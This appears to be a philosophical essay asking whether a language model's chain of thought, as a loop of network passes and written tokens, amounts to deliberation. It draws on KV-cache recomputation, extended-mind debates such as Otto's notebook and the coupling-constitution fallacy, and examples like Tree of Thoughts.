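Suppose a language model has to multiply 347 by 26 and can't do it in a single pass. It writes that 347 × 6 is 2082 and that 347 × 20 is 6940, then adds the two to get 9022. Each run of the network added only one token, so no single run did the multiplication. But each step led to the next and the answer is right, so something did multiply the numbers, and the obvious candidate is the network together with its growing text.

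A computer running a spreadsheet is similar. In one clock cycle, its processor might add two numbers or copy one to memory. Running the spreadsheet takes billions of these cycles, and memory stores the results of each for later ones to use. If a chain of thought works the same way, the network and the text deliberate together over many passes, and no single pass contains the whole process.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as S_(k+1) = S_k ⊕ M(S_k). S_k is the text after k written tokens, M is one run of the network, including the choice of a token, and ⊕ adds that token to the end of the text. Even if M only reacts, the process that repeats it could deliberate, just as Sloman's deliberative systems can consist of reactive mechanisms.

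A forward pass does far more than a clock cycle, though. It can chain several facts, and in Leela's case it may even compare two lines of play, so the loop view doesn't imply that a pass only reacts. The presence of text also doesn't mean that the loop does the computation. GPT-5.5 multiplies four-digit numbers almost perfectly without writing any steps, so if it did write them, they might not affect the answer. The loop does the multiplication only if later passes use what earlier ones wrote.

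### From multiplying to choosing a method

*Open-ended duration* is the only test that the loop can meet and a single forward pass fails by design. Multiplying 347 by 26 digit by digit takes six small products, while multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400. The model can keep writing until it has computed them all, unless it reaches its length limit.

Writing also helps with *free recombination*. Once the model has written 2082, every layer can use the number to add, to check whether it is even, or to compare it with a rough estimate.

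Long multiplication still isn't deliberation, because there is only one correct next step. But suppose the model first considers how to calculate 347 × 26. It writes that working digit by digit takes six products, while rounding 347 up to 350 takes two, 350 × 26 and 3 × 26, and then a subtraction. At this point the text contains two *represented possibilities*, neither of which the model has carried out, and the number of products each requires. The model then chooses to round and gets 9100 − 78 = 9022. Researchers could test for *compared alternatives* by changing "two" to "ten" before the model chooses and letting it continue. If it then worked digit by digit, its choice would depend on the comparison.

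The last step of this comparison would still happen inside a pass, when the network reads both costs and favors the smaller one, but earlier passes would have worked out those costs. To make the same choice without writing, the network would have to work out and compare both costs within its layers, and no experiment has yet shown a language model doing that.

### Deleting the cache after every token

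Suppose the software deleted the KV cache after each token and rebuilt it from the text. To write 100 tokens after a 50-token prompt, the network would have to compute 9,950 columns instead of 149. But apart from small rounding differences, it would write the same answer, given the same random choices of token. As Levy and colleagues point out, the network can recompute everything in the cache from the tokens.

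The text and the weights determine the model's state. If someone copied the text of a half-finished multiplication to another computer with the same weights, that computer would finish the calculation. Any unwritten plan in the activations would reappear too, because the same text produces the same activations.

The fact that the text fixes the model's state doesn't show that the deliberation is in the text. If the software always picks the most likely token, the prompt and the weights fix everything the model will write, but it would be odd to say that the deliberation is in the prompt. The text differs from the prompt because recovering the state from it takes less serial work. Given the full text, the network can rebuild the cache by processing all the tokens in parallel, so the serial depth is only that of one pass, however long the text took to write. Given only the prompt, it would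 have to repeat every step in order.

Conversely, the software could erase all the text except the newest token, keep the cache, and still get 9022, because the network reads the stored keys and values rather than the earlier words. The model could still use the working, though a person could no longer follow it. The text and the cache record the same state, but the text is compact and readable, while the cache is much larger and ready for the network to use.

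When the model adds 2082 to 6940, attention can retrieve whatever the network computed at "2082". This might include that the number is even or slightly over 2,000, although the text mentions neither.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds and can add one word each time. The comparison shows why the model has to write 2082 down before it can start again from the bottom layer. But the person would have only the words, while the network also recovers its earlier processing. The comparison would be closer if the person, each time they returned to the board, relived every thought they had at every earlier word.

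The text determines the model's activations, so they can't carry on a separate deliberation that would continue if the text were changed. But the text needn't contain everything the model compares, because later positions can read internal results from earlier ones. For example, the model could write "train or plane?" and retrieve an estimate of each travel time through attention without writing down either estimate.

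Researchers could measure how much the model relies on these unwritten results. The line "2082" could come from 347 × 6 or from 694 × 3. If they copied the cache entries at "2082" from one problem into the other, the written number would stay the same, so any change in the later steps would have to come from something other than the number. The experiment that copied cache entries between filler dots used this method. The dots were identical in both questions, and copying the entries changed some of the answers.

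### A different meaning of "reactive"

In their commentary on Claude's workspace, Dehaene and Naccache write that transformers "only process information in a reactive mode", because a transformer only passes information forward, while loops between brain regions sustain activity in the human workspace. They name two factors that may reduce this difference. First, the layers carry out serial steps, for instance in mental arithmetic, so depth could substitute for the way brain activity develops over time. Second, as long as a model keeps producing tokens, it forms a dynamic loop that links its current representations to what it has written and will write.

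They call a transformer "reactive" because it has no activity of its own, whereas a brain stays active at rest. Sloman uses the word differently. A chess program that does nothing until its opponent moves also lacks such activity but still compares moves, while a resting brain can be active without comparing anything. So a transformer could be reactive in their sense and deliberative in Sloman's. For long deliberation, the loop through successive tokens matters more than the layers, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

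*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that writing tokens and reading them back may be one way a model computes with its workspace. On this view, the workspace has no limit on its serial depth, but after every pass it is interrupted by a narrow channel, the written token. A person, by contrast, can hold a thought and develop it over many cycles without putting it into words.

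The model has an advantage in memory because attention can retrieve its earlier internal states exactly, while the contents of human working memory fade within seconds. The Anthropic researchers mention a possible human parallel, a theory that brief changes in the connections between neurons can store an item without continuous activity until a cue brings it back.

The narrow channel does little harm in long multiplication, because the addition needs only the number 2082. It could matter more when a model compares two essays or two approaches to a proof, which may differ in more ways than a few words can capture. Attention could still bring some of that detail to the higher layers at later positions, but the lower layers would have to rely on what the model wrote.

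### Otto's notebook and the mathematician's pencil

Philosophers were debating whether written notes can be part of thinking long before language models reasoned in chain of thought. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks there. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto's mind extends into the notebook.

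In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa reply with a joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil must think that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is "coupled to the mathematician". They call the mistake of treating whatever is coupled to a system as part of that system the coupling-constitution fallacy. A notebook doesn't become part of someone's mind because they rely on it, just as the nerves that make a muscle contract aren't part of the muscle.

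They argue that a process is cognitive because of the kind of process it is. They propose that a cognitive process must involve nonderived content, meaning content that doesn't come from a social convention. The written number 2082 means what it does because people agreed on how to write numbers, but a thought about 2082 doesn't depend on an agreement in that way.

Adams and Aizawa also quote Clark's reply that Otto's notebook and a biological memory might follow the same principles if we describe both as storing and retrieving information. They answer that DVD players and phones process information too, but not as brains do. This is less of a problem for the loop, because the network is its only processor and the text just stores results, like a computer's memory.

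The pencil joke also misrepresents the loop view, which holds that the mathematician and the written figures calculate together. This doesn't require the written 2082 to think by itself, any more than it requires a single neuron in the mathematician's brain to do so. Adams and Aizawa can fairly ask for a reason to believe this beyond the fact that the parts are connected, and for deliberation the five tests provide one. Editing a cost that a model is about to compare might change its choice, whereas editing a log file that it writes to but never reads would not, even though the log is also connected to the model.

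The requirement of nonderived content is harder to assess because philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a language model has such content. If nothing does, the requirement rules out thinking in a single pass as well as in the loop, so it favors neither.

If the network's activations have content of their own, the written tokens may too. Levy and colleagues imagine a process that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 when it reads the number back. Long multiplication would still work with 2092 and 6950 on the page instead of 2082 and 6940. The role of these numerals in the calculation would depend on how the network used them, regardless of what they meant to a human reader.

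Adams and Aizawa distinguish between where a representation came from and what gives it its content. They say that nobody could have pictured a car before people invented cars, yet a mental image of a car doesn't get its content from a convention. The same reasoning would apply to the objection that the network learned to use numbers such as "2082" from human writing.

### When the system writes its own notes

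Clark returned to these questions in *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025), which describes a system called Digital Andy. It combines a version of GPT-3.5 with a database of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, an app searches the database, adds the most relevant passages to the prompt and sends it to the model.

Digital Andy resembles Otto with his notebook, except that Otto decides to consult the notebook, while the app decides for the model. The app also starts and finishes every exchange, so the model could just as well be an extension of the app. The paper calls this the agency problem and concludes that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, though the three authors don't all agree on how much the problem matters. Newer systems avoid the problem because the model decides when to search.

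A model that writes its own reasoning is closer to Otto than Digital Andy is. An outside program starts each run of the network, but it contributes only a random choice among tokens that the network has scored. The network's output determines the text and, within the length limit, when the reasoning ends.

The fact that the model writes the text isn't enough to answer Adams and Aizawa's objection. A spider makes its own web, but the web isn't part of the spider. The mathematician also writes their own notes. And the architecture processes a line in the same way whether the model or a researcher wrote it.

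Their objection is even weaker because the model depends so completely on the text. If the mathematician puts down the pencil, they can keep thinking and still remember the problem, so we can easily describe them as a thinker who uses paper. Levy and colleagues consider "scratchpad" a misleading name for a chain of thought because people use a scratchpad to supplement their memory, while a language model keeps nothing but the text from one run to the next, apart from a cache that it could rebuild from the tokens.

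Whatever deliberates has to extend over many passes, and it needs the tokens to do so. If no tokens were carried forward, a hundred passes would produce the first token a hundred separate times. This holds even if, as a critic might say, the network deliberates and the text is its tool. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call the text a part or a tool, and it doesn't affect the results of the five tests.

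Training strengthens the connection between model and text, because reinforcement learning adjusts the network to work with the kind of text it produces. Learning to multiply on paper at school similarly trains people to work with what they write, but they also learn many other ways of thinking.

The text may still contribute to some answers and not others. Smart and colleagues point out that someone who could work out 777 × 999 in their head may use paper anyway, and that the paper can then count as part of the calculation. Likewise, a model's written steps contribute to its answer if it uses them, even if it could have answered without them. Steps it doesn't use don't contribute, just as a notebook wouldn't be part of Inga's memory if she looked up an address in it and then ignored it.

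Clark's conditions for an extended mind also need some adjustment. The resource has to be reliably available and easy to access, and the person has to trust its contents more or less automatically. A chain of thought meets the first two conditions, but models sometimes reject what they have written, as one did in the base-16 problem. Automatic trust makes sense for a remembered address, but it would be a weakness in deliberation because a system that accepted every line it wrote could never correct a bad comparison.

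In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher suggest a more suitable condition. (Fred Adams, who made the pencil joke, is a different person.) They deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the coupling-constitution fallacy, and propose that cognition spreads across a connected system only when the whole system takes responsibility for its semantic activity, roughly what it says and means. One way to apply this to a language model is to ask whether it notices and repairs errors in its own text. The model in the base-16 problem did, but a model that carries an inserted mistake through to its answer does not.

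### When outside code makes the comparison

In some systems, a separate program does the comparing. In Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, a language model proposes several possible next steps and rates them, and ordinary code keeps the most promising ones and prompts the model to continue from there. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 1, 2, 3 and 4. Starting with 3 × 4 leaves 1, 2 and 12, which can make 24, while starting with 4 − 3 leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can make at most 4. If the model rates the two positions accordingly, the code continues with 3 × 4. The complete system compares alternatives as clearly as a chess program does, and changing a stored rating could change its choice. But the model can rate each position in a separate run, without having both in its input. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, distinguishes language models from the software built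 around them. The distinction matters here because the system's success need not show that the model itself compared the positions. The model is a component of the program's deliberation, by the reasoning that Smart and colleagues apply to Digital Andy. If the model instead wrote both positions and their ratings in its own chain of thought and chose between them by reading the ratings, the comparison would depend on the network rather than on a rule that a programmer wrote.
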